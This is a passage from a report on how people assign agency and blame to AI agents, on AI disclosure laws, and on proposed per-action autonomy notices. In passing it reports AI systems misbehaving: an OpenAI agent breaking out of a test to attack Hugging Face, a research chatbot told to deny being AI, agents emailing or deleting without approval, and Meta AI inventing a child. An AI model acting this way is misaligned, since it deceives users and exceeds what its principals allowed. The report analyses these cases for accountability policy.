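People blamed the human more in every role, by 20 to 40 points. The largest gap was for carrying out an order, perhaps because a person can refuse a criminal order and participants doubted that an AI could. The two columns come partly from separately recruited groups, and the people in the role-swap experiment were older on average, so the exact gaps are less certain than the overall pattern.

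The first three experiments never mentioned the company that made the AI. In the fourth, the company had either found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, or skipped the tests. The company scored roughly 80 for causing the losses in both versions, although it was much further removed from the crime than the AI was. Adding the company barely changed the AI's ratings. Brown's ratings fell, and the drop was clear in the version where he had asked only for money, even though that version now also had him leave the AI unsupervised.

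Some philosophers and lawyers worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which software becomes so autonomous that nobody can be held responsible for what it does. Carro and Lagnado found no such gap in people's intuitions. Their participants blamed both the AI and the developer, the AI heavily, and they blamed the user less when there was another human to blame.

In the fifth experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, although his conduct was the same. Describing a product as several cooperating parts may therefore make its user look less responsible. The experiment didn't include the developer, so it can't show whether a company would also look less responsible.

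Written scenarios make these judgements much easier than they are in real life. Participants read that the AI had decided "autonomously", so they never had to infer this from a name, a voice or an unexpected message. The experiments show how people assign responsibility when they believe software chose its own steps, but not whether product design produces that belief. All five also used the same crime, and participants had no money, job or friendship at stake. People may judge differently when their own assistant has embarrassed them in front of a client.

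Other research gives mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable, as critics of humanlike design fear. But they also cite a study in which a robot received less blame than a human or a corporation for the same decision, and another on healthcare in which humans and AI received about equal blame.

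### The dispute over human verbs

If beliefs about software affect blame, the words that reporters and lawmakers use might too. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that they do. When a law refers to a decision that "AI makes", it can hide the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. Companies also benefit from such language, because responsibility seems less clear when a system "decided" something than when a company deployed a product with known limitations.

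Brookings recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for software, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. A rule could state which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it and what thresholds apply, instead of stating that "AI verifies identity". This is good advice for programs that score job applications or compare photographs, because a regulator can then see what to test and whom to ask when a program fails.

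This advice works less well for agents, and none of the recommended verbs describes what happened at Hugging Face. Writing only that OpenAI "ran a test" would leave out the attack, while writing that OpenAI "hacked Hugging Face" could suggest that an employee had chosen the target. Brookings accepts that "agent" has a legitimate technical meaning, but warns that human language can imply agency "where none exists". The word does describe something about a system that finds its own way out of a test environment, whether or not the system has a mind.

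California's complaint combines the two approaches. It describes agents that "launched a cyberattack" and models that take "deceptive" actions, but also refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and sets out what the company allegedly did wrong. The verbs do not weaken the accusation, because the complaint also names the company. Similarly, in the fourth blame experiment, once the story mentioned the developer, participants held it responsible, even when the AI had chosen the crime.

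"Grok apologizes" is misleading partly because the verb implies that someone with authority accepted fault, and partly because the sentence omits xAI's silence. Verbs for observable acts, such as "sent", "deleted" or "published", are less risky because anyone with the log can check them without having to establish remorse or intent. Even "chose" can be accurate if it means that the software, and not a person, selected one of several actions.

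Brookings argues from how laws work and does not test whether human verbs change whom people blame. Researchers could test this by giving people the same story about Grok under different headlines, varying whether the verb is human and whether xAI is named. If naming the company made more difference than changing the verb, editors could worry less about "said" and more about whether the headline names the company.

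## What telling people "this is AI" does and does not change

A headline that names xAI lets readers know which company is responsible for Grok's posts. Lawmakers have mostly asked companies instead to make sure people know they are dealing with AI and not a person, as the chatbot laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 require.

### Disclosure laws in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people who interact with one directly know it is AI by the first interaction at the latest, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The duty doesn't apply where this is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, or to some systems that police and other authorities use to investigate crime. Fines can reach 15 million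 euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Within Article 50, it changed only a paragraph about codes of practice. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the package also gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet a separate requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. That extension has now expired.

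The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an unprompted message as an interaction, so software that writes first needs a notice too. Calling a product an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, services for children and health advice. Companies can rely on the exception for obvious cases only when there is "almost no doubt left".

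Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it acts. If an agent emails a customer about an unpaid plumbing bill, the customer should learn that the sender is AI and which plumber it works for. This helps the customer work out who set the goal, but it doesn't show whether the plumber asked for the email or even knows about it. It also goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article more narrowly.

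California's first law on the subject, passed in 2018, made it illegal to use a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who disclosed the bot did not violate it.

A second Californian law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since January 2026. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a company must state that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was, and must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires the company to remind these minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that the chatbot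 is not human and that they should take a break.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, which goes further for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI openly sells ChatGPT as AI, so he would have learned little from a notice saying that it was AI.

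The June version of California's SB 1119, as analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is "sentient, conscious, or human". A notice alone can't do this, because a chatbot that calls itself AI can still claim to be conscious. The bill would also turn off long-term memory unless a parent allowed it, and block notifications at certain hours. Children would then see fewer features that make a chatbot seem to think about them between chats. Companies would have until July 2027 to comply with most of the bill.

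New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Unlike California's reminders, New York's are for users of every age.

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and work assistants, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Companies must tell users that they are interacting with AI, not a real person. When a user shows signs of dependence, the company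 must display a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated, and must remind the user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. China dealt with AI agents separately that month (Zhao, *China's new AI rules*).

| Law | Status | When people must learn that it is AI | What else they must learn about the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | On whose behalf an agent acts (guidelines only) |
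| California's bot law | Applies since July 2019 | When a bot would otherwise deceive them to make a sale or win a vote | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | Applies since January 2026 | When they might take a companion for a human; always for known minors, with reminders | That companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | When a child uses a companion chatbot (June version) | That the company may notify a linked parent (June version) |
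| New York's companion law | Applies since November 2025 | At the start and at least every three hours | Nothing about what the software can do |
| China's rules on humanlike services | Apply since July 2026 | While using the service, with pop-ups on signs of dependence | How long they have been using it |

The warning about parents in SB 1119 is the only item in the table that describes something the system might do without the user's approval. Apart from that warning, these laws let a company comply without explaining what its software can do. Other laws may fill part of the gap. The European Commission points out that EU consumer law already requires sellers to describe a product's main characteristics before a customer signs a contract. But that information goes to the buyer, who may not be the person receiving an agent's email.

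### The same notice for different events

Suppose a landlord receives an email labeled "written by AI" that asks for a repair. The tenant may have asked for the email and approved every word. The tenant may have set a timer months ago that sends a request whenever a repair is overdue. Or an agent may have read the tenant's messages, found a complaint about a leak, and contacted the landlord without asking the tenant. The label is true in all three cases, but the landlord can't tell from it which one happened or whether the tenant knows about the email.

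Similarly, Snapchat's users already knew in 2023 that My AI was AI, and another notice would not have explained the Story that appeared on its account.

In the New York parents' group, the name "Meta AI" above the comment was more useful. It gave readers a good reason to disbelieve the claim about a child, but they couldn't learn about Meta's one-hour rule from it. A label can therefore correct a false belief about who is speaking without correcting one about why.

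Some software that looks autonomous doesn't need a notice. The European Commission excludes simple automatic replies that don't use AI, such as traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick answers. This is sensible in a law about AI, and few people need a warning about an out-of-office email. But a scripted reply with a friendly name and a typing indicator can look as deliberate as one from a language model. Labeling such a script "AI" might make things worse, given the effect of labels that Langer and colleagues found.

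A notice could even lead people to attribute more agency to the software in some cases. Someone who assumes that an employee wrote a friendly message has no reason to think the software decided anything. Once they learn that no employee was involved, they may conclude that the software decided to write it. This is an inference, but it fits Sundar and Nass's finding that people treat the computer itself as a source.

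Notices are still useful. Someone who is about to send money to a new friend, or who wants a human to hear a complaint, needs to know whether they are dealing with a person. The Commission lists impersonation and fraud among the risks the rules should reduce, and a clear notice addresses both directly. The Commission also wants notices to help people avoid relying on AI too much and adjust how far they trust it. That is harder, because how far to trust an agent with access to an inbox depends mainly on what it can send or delete.

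### A month with Day

In the study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, half of the 22 adult participants sometimes felt that a chatbot called Day had its own agenda, although all 22 had signed a consent form stating that they would talk to an AI chatbot that mimics human behaviour. Each participant talked to Day for about a month in the summer of 2025. Together they had some 192 conversations with it, which lasted about 75 hours.

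Day sent the first message when a participant opened a chat, usually a question such as how they had slept. Two language models produced its side of the conversation. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through everything the participant had said so far and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to the person, and goals for the next conversation. For one participant, the goals included exploring the roots of their guilt and its effect on their relationships. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received these notes and wrote the messages.

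The researchers also gave Day one of two strategies. "Vertical" Day kept asking about the same subject, even when the participant tried to avoid it. "Horizontal" Day had instructions to get bored and change the subject. They switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants used both versions.

The participants who suspected an agenda were right. The researchers had set the general aim, Gemini had worked out specific goals for each person, and Claude chose the words. Day could not change anything outside the conversation, so its real autonomy was limited, but it pursued goals that nobody had told the participants about. They could not tell this from knowing that Day was AI. "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," one said afterwards.

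Day also contradicted the consent form, because the researchers had instructed it to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being AI and said it was "just Day". A commercial chatbot that replied like this in the EU would go against the Commission's guidelines, under which a system should disclose what it is when someone asks. Five participants objected to Day's claims of physical activity. One said that Day's claim to have eaten lunch should have made the conversation more immersive but had the opposite effect.

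Even so, people treated Day socially. One participant stopped teasing it because he felt he was being mean to someone. Another thought she had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it. Nine of the 22 sometimes called it "he" or "she", though pronouns are weak evidence of what people believe.

The most quoted remark in the study is "It has a mind of its own." The introduction credits it to one participant and the results section to another, who explains what she meant. When she complained to ChatGPT, it agreed with her and she continued to "spiral", but Day said it was more curious about something else, which changed her train of thought. She was describing Day's effect on the conversation and need not have believed that Day was conscious.

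### What the participants learned at the end

After the month of chats, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. Participants first reviewed their own conversations and then read excerpts from other people's. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's profile of them, its stored memories, its advice on how to talk to them and its goals.

According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, this changed how all 22 participants saw Day's intentions, although one said it didn't matter, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Some participants felt empowered. Twelve wanted to set limits for Day themselves, for example by telling it not to dig so deep when they were tired. Others were disenchanted, and one man would have preferred not to know, because he would have kept looking for "hooks" in the conversation.

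One woman thought that seeing Day's plan would help her organise her side of the conversation, but she also concluded that "Day was the mastermind". An accurate explanation seems to have made the software look more like an agent to her. Her reaction is a reasonable response to learning that a system has kept a file on someone and planned what to ask them next.

The explanation corrected some mistakes. Eleven participants became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had thought Day had learned not to go deeper, but the horizontal version never went deeper with anybody. Still, 16 said Day had adapted to them, and participants kept saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". They were partly right, since the model adjusted its replies to what they wrote, and "wanted depth" is a fair short description of the vertical strategy.

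The study of 22 people shows that adults who know a chatbot is AI can still feel guilty about teasing it and can remain unaware that it has goals for them. It can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers recruited participants through a chain of personal contacts, and their average age was 24. The participants were also paid, and one said she had talked more personally than usual because the research was about values.

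The study also had no comparison group. No participants learned Day's goals at the beginning or talked to a version without goals, so the study can't establish how much difference the goals or their disclosure made. The interviewers belonged to the team that had built Day, which may have influenced how openly people criticised it. Because the explanation came at the end, there is no record of whether anyone would have used Day differently afterwards.

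### When a notice changes what people do

The strongest evidence that a notice can affect behaviour comes from a sales experiment that predates modern chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who received sales calls from either human workers or a voice chatbot. When customers didn't know the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

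The disclosed chatbot seemed less knowledgeable and less empathetic to customers, although its abilities were the same, and they were more abrupt with it. The notice had such a large effect partly because customers didn't expect it. In 2019, a customer who heard a fluent voice on the phone would have assumed it belonged to a person. Many people are also glad of an excuse to end a sales call. Sales fell less among customers with more experience of AI, so the same notice might well reduce sales less today.

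The comparison group, as in Shechtman and Horowitz's scripted conversations, thought they were dealing with a human. Neither experiment shows what happens when someone opens an app called ChatGPT and reads that it is AI.

Labels on written arguments seem to matter less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some read that the author was an AI, some read that it was a human expert, and some saw no label. Most people believed the label they saw, but the messages changed people's views by about the same amount in every group. A reader can judge an argument without caring much who wrote it, while a customer on the phone is also deciding whether to be polite to the caller. Regulators who hope a notice will make people more careful should not assume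 it will work equally well everywhere.

Sales and persuasion are also different from agency attribution. A customer may hang up on a chatbot because it seems incompetent, without having any view on whether it has intentions. The evidence gives little reason to expect a short notice to change beliefs about AI's mental capacities much. Even Chen and colleagues' much longer machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings of those capacities.

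### Reminders for people who already know

Repeated reminders are mainly meant to protect people who might become too attached to a companion chatbot, but these people may like the chatbot partly *because* it isn't human. Four participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* said they could tell Day, a chatbot, more because it wouldn't judge them. One said that some things were easier to say to an AI than to a person who might turn up in class the following week. A reminder that Day was not human would have confirmed his reason for feeling safe.

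He might still have been wrong about his privacy. Another participant, who kept details of her relationship from her friends, said that Day could take her secrets "to the grave". But the researchers stored the conversations and showed anonymised excerpts from some of them to other participants. They had warned everyone beforehand that other people might read the messages and asked them to chat as if they were in a coffee shop. Telling users that no human is in the conversation could easily make them forget that humans can read it later. One participant did remember this, saying that he wasn't worried about the AI judging him but that "the Internet would judge me".

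The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders that a chatbot is AI may do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know what it is, so the reminder corrects no mistake. For someone isolated who has nobody else to confide in, it may emphasise that no person is listening, possibly at the worst moment of a difficult conversation. The risk is plausible, but their argument doesn't establish how many users a reminder would hurt. Other users may get so used to the reminders that they stop noticing them, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness".

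The timing of a reminder affects both risks. Under California's SB 243, a teenager who talks to a companion for three hours without stopping will see a reminder, but one who talks for twenty minutes at a time, ten times a day, may see only the initial disclosure. China's pop-ups appear when a user shows signs of dependence, so they should reach more of the users regulators worry about. But if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, these users are also the most likely to find the message painful.

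California's reminder also combines two messages that could have different effects, a suggestion to take a break and a statement that the chatbot isn't human. The suggestion gives users something to do, whatever they believe about the chatbot. The statement is useful only to someone who has forgotten or doubted it. If teenagers spend less time with companion chatbots after seeing the reminder, the suggestion alone could explain the change, and their beliefs about the software might not have changed.

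## What a disclosure of real autonomy would have to say

A teenager who reads that a companion chatbot isn't human still doesn't know whether a timer triggers its messages or what it can do without approval. A notice could explain both, but it would have to avoid describing a rule as a decision, as "Meta AI noticed your question" would if an hour without a reply triggered the comment. It would also have to avoid calling a system "just a tool" when it can send email, spend money or delete files without approval.

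Mistaking an agent for a tool is usually more dangerous than the reverse, because someone who makes that mistake has little reason to check what the agent did overnight. But a company can't fix this by describing everything as autonomous, because people would then mistake ordinary tools for agents. One sentence can't cover a whole product either. "ChatGPT can act for you" is true of a dot but misleading about an ordinary chat. An accurate notice has to describe a particular action, whereas most published proposals describe the system.

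### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They divide it into five levels according to the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a single hypothetical agent that helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States and has the same model and tools at every level.

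| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | It drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user, who can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | It does the work and asks for the user's views, but the user can't take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
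| 5 | Observer | It does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

An "operator" on this scale is a user who directs the work, not the person or company that sets the system up. The same agent fits every row, which supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is partly a design decision. However capable the model is, the company chooses whether to let its software act without being asked.

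Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy. A disclosure that gave only the level of autonomy would therefore make the first agent sound more alarming than one that can access a bank account but often asks for advice.

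The numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative. A customer who read "Level 3" or "consultant" on a product page would need to know which scale it came from.

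*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that has a simpler scale, with agents that can run at "assist", "approve" or "autopilot". At the default setting, "approve", agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change might alter their own permissions. The word "approve" would mislead a user who didn't also read which actions it covers.

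A bigger gap in the five levels is that they don't cover software that acts without being asked. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Apparently nobody in the parents' group asked Meta AI for anything, so there was no user whose role the scale could describe.

### Identifiers and records

Records can fill this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, monitoring while the agent runs, and logs of its inputs and outputs. An identifier could come with an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, its permissions and the people and companies behind it. A full card and a detailed log could together answer all four questions about an action.

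A related proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would give an ID to each *instance* of a system, which is roughly one user's chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and links to its maintenance history. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them, so an investigator may need more than the product's name. A user could see the ID by hovering over an icon in the chat. An attacker might forge an ID, alter it in transit or attach a genuine one to another system, so the recipient also needs a way to verify it.

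Companies have adopted a narrower kind of identifier. Under the Web Bot Auth protocol, the company that runs an agent digitally signs the agent's requests to websites, and each website can check the signature against the company's published key. By September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and an Amazon service for running agents were signing their requests, and Google was signing some of its own, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). In October, a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed signatures on a small share of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta had not announced the change, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

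Such a signature shows which service sent a request, but not who asked for it or what they allowed. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses this difference between identity and authority. A shop may know that a purchase came from Muse without knowing whether the customer set a spending limit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has complained that sites see the agent but not the person using it. Its customers can now block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the rest (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

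Standards for recording who delegated what are much less advanced. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, to hold a session on the problem. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan describes a session under the same name at its San Francisco meeting later that year. In December, shops still had no standard way to record a customer's instructions to Muse.

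### What developers leave out

Companies could publish much of this information without waiting for a standard, but many don't. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common for safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were blank.

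| What the researchers found in public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for telling people that it is AI | 21 |
| Stable technical details that let websites recognise it | 7 |
| Web traffic that imitates an ordinary browser | 6 |
| A detailed record of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| A way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts autonomously | 4 |

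A blank entry doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The data also stop at the end of 2025, before the EU's disclosure duty applied, so some companies may have added notices since.

The index also shows why a single label for a whole product can mislead. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 on the five-level scale and "deep research", a feature of the same kind of product, at levels 3 to 5. They warn that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without approval. A salesperson could therefore truthfully say that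 Breeze requires approval by default, even if a customer's agent could change a record without it.

Outsiders have little information about the most autonomous products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, and only four have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. One of the most autonomous was Perplexity's browser Comet, which carries out a task without giving the user an easy way to intervene. Perplexity justified ignoring the files in which websites ask automated visitors to stay away by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant." Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

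### Relational transparency

*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how users treat the software than on what it can do. In three workshops, 22 researchers who work with interviews and similar material used a chatbot to summarise fictional transcripts, then discussed the experience. Participants tended to describe the chatbot as a tool, but praised it and asked for its opinion. Gulay and colleagues call this mismatch *relational dissonance*, and don't consider it a mistake.

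Gulay and colleagues propose *relational transparency*, which means making changes in the relationship between a user and a chatbot visible to users, designers and regulators. The chatbot's interface might alert users to a change as it happens or summarise it afterwards. The system would log the changes, and auditors might eventually publish "relational nutrition labels" that summarise how a product tends to relate to people. They left building prototypes to future work.

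The workshops provide only weak support for a new kind of warning. The researchers asked participants to work "in partnership with your AI", which may have encouraged the behaviour they observed. The alerts also wouldn't show what triggered a message or what the software could send. They might even backfire, because a program that comments on how its user has been talking to it could seem more like an observer with opinions. But the proposal does account for changes in a user's view during a conversation, which a single notice at the start can't address.

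### A notice for each action

The notice below combines parts of these proposals with the four questions. It is this report's own suggestion, and nobody has tested it on users.

| Field | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The request, timer or event that started the action, and when |
| Goal | What the action was for, and which person or company decided that |
| Steps the model chose | What the software worked out for itself |
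| Permissions | What it could have changed at that moment without asking |
| Human approval | Who approved this action, and when, or "none" |
| How to stop it | A control that the person reading can use, or the name of someone who has one |

The product's ordinary software, not the model, should fill in these fields from its logs and settings, because the model can produce a plausible explanation for an action even when that explanation is wrong.

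The notice's approval field should give the date of the approval and say what the person agreed to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how products ask for consent, describes options such as "always allow" and permissions that last a whole session, which turn many decisions into one. "Approved by the user" might refer to a click on this email or to a click three weeks ago on something else.

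The timing of a disclosure also matters. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a test for whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my reservation", the agent may do so if it has searched every booking and found only one, or if it has asked the user which one to cancel. It may also cancel one and then mention that a second matches, but only while the user can still undo the cancellation. By this standard, even a perfect notice doesn't excuse sending an email that has already gone out, though it may help the user deal with the consequences.

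Here is the notice for three earlier cases. "Not known" marks what can't be determined from the accounts of those cases. The companies, or the owner of the Moltbook agent, may have records with the missing information.

| Field | Meta AI's comment in the parents' group | The Moltbook post that opened the "Church of Molt" | The email Instinct sent for Katie Jacobs Stanton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Probably an hour without a reply, under Meta's published rule | *Not known*: a timer or a message from the owner | *Not known* |
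| Goal | Answering a neglected question, set by Meta | *Not known*: the owner, Moltbook's instruction file or the model may have supplied it | *Not known*: perhaps a broad request from Stanton |
| Steps the model chose | The wording, including the invented child | *Not known*: anything from a few phrases to the whole idea | *Not known*, beyond the fact that the software sent the email |
| Permissions | Publishing a comment; *anything more is not known* | Posting on Moltbook; *anything more is not known* | Sending email for her; *anything more is not known* |
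| Human approval | None from anyone in the group | *Not known* | None, according to Stanton |
| How to stop it | A group administrator could turn the feature off, but the parent could not | The owner could stop the agent, but readers could not | Stanton could disconnect her email, and did |

Meta's column is the fullest, mainly because Meta had published its rule. If the comment had included even one line, such as "Posted automatically after an hour without replies. Nobody reviewed it", the parents would have had the explanation missing from the chatbot's apology. The Moltbook column is nearly empty, but more can be disclosed about posts on that forum. The published instructions for the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran there include the timer, the goal and the choices left to the model.

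The third column shows that the most autonomous action may be the hardest to explain from outside. Only the company's log could supply the missing details. The email's recipient would have needed less, perhaps just "Sent by an AI assistant for Katie Jacobs Stanton, who has not read it".

### Would anyone read it?

Most people would ignore most of these notices, because an agent might take hundreds of steps in an afternoon and nobody will read six fields about each. Requests for approval have the same weakness, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge when they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping".

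A notice can be useful even if people rarely open it. Few people read every line of a bank statement, but they can check it when a payment looks wrong. The product could show one short line beside each action, keep the other fields behind a link, and interrupt the user only for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared several ways of dividing up the decisions. Participants saw 18 scripted actions by an assistant, each with the relevant data, recipient or amount. In one version, they had to allow or deny all 18. In another, they decided on ten and the software handled the other eight automatically. In a third, the software followed rules that the participants had written. The display put the tool's technical name in a separate pop-up, which seems sensible because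 someone deciding whether to send money needs the amount and the recipient first.

A disclosure doesn't help a person who never becomes suspicious enough to look for it. For that person, limits on what the software can do matter more than any description of it.

### Would companies fill it in honestly?

A seller can exaggerate its product's autonomy to attract customers, as Air AI allegedly did, and the same seller might call the product a simple tool once it has caused harm. A notice written by the company could therefore serve as an advertisement or an excuse.

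Specific fields make it harder for a disclosure to mislead. "Semi-autonomous" can mean almost anything, whereas "Stanton approved this email at 10:14" is either true or false and can be checked against a log. A knowingly false entry would also give regulators clearer evidence of deception than a vague slogan does. But the company usually holds the log, so someone independent has to be able to inspect it.

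Feng and colleagues suggest *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy, to an outside body such as a government institute or METR, which would test the agent and certify its maximum level. The proposed test starts with no user help and adds help until the agent succeeds often enough at its tasks. It therefore measures competence as well as independence. An agent that sends emails without asking but often gets them wrong could fail the first round and miss the top level, even though its emails reach people without anyone approving them. A certifier should also record what the agent does when nobody stops it.

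US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A registry or certificate would do little about agents that never declare themselves. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. It advises organisations to protect important actions, whoever seems to be taking them, by capping spending, checking again with the customer, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the result. These measures would work even if the agent's maker had described it dishonestly.

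### Who should see the records?

A log detailed enough to explain an agent's action can expose the person it acted for. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the full goal would learn far more than it does from an ordinary booking. *Visibility into AI Agents* makes the broader point that when agents handle most of people's affairs, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the people.

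The recipient of an action doesn't need the whole log, though. The airline needs to know that the agent may buy a ticket and how much it may spend, but not about the interview. The user should be able to see everything, and an investigator who shows good reason could get access to particular records. Chan and colleagues suggest such limits on how many records each party can see and in how much detail. The approach also calls for short storage periods where little is at stake. Some risk remains, because a company can lose or misuse a log it keeps, and deleting the log early may leave a later complaint without evidence.

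### When autonomy changes halfway

A notice can also become false while the software is running. If Summer Yue's explanation of her deleted emails is right, "Will ask before acting" was a fair description of her OpenClaw agent until the software shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction. A certificate would also become inaccurate if a new tool changed what the agent could do, so Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew it after such changes.

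The product should therefore write the notice when each action happens, using the permissions then in force, and alert the user if those permissions have widened. Preventing the change is better still. If the approval rule is in a permission system that the model can't edit, it will still apply even if a sentence is lost from the conversation. PegasusAI Studio's restriction on edits outside the project folders serves this purpose.

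Agents that create other agents make the record harder to keep. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens, a common way to give a program limited access to an account, can't connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. The user might see an action by a program they have never heard of. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each new instance's ID to that of the instance that started it, so an investigator could trace an action back to the original request.

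### Designs that need fewer notices

Some misunderstandings are easier to prevent than to explain, because preventing them doesn't require anyone to understand how a language model works. Separate accounts for xAI and Grok would have shown readers which of them had apologised. When My AI stopped responding, Snapchat could have shown a message from Snap saying that its servers were down.

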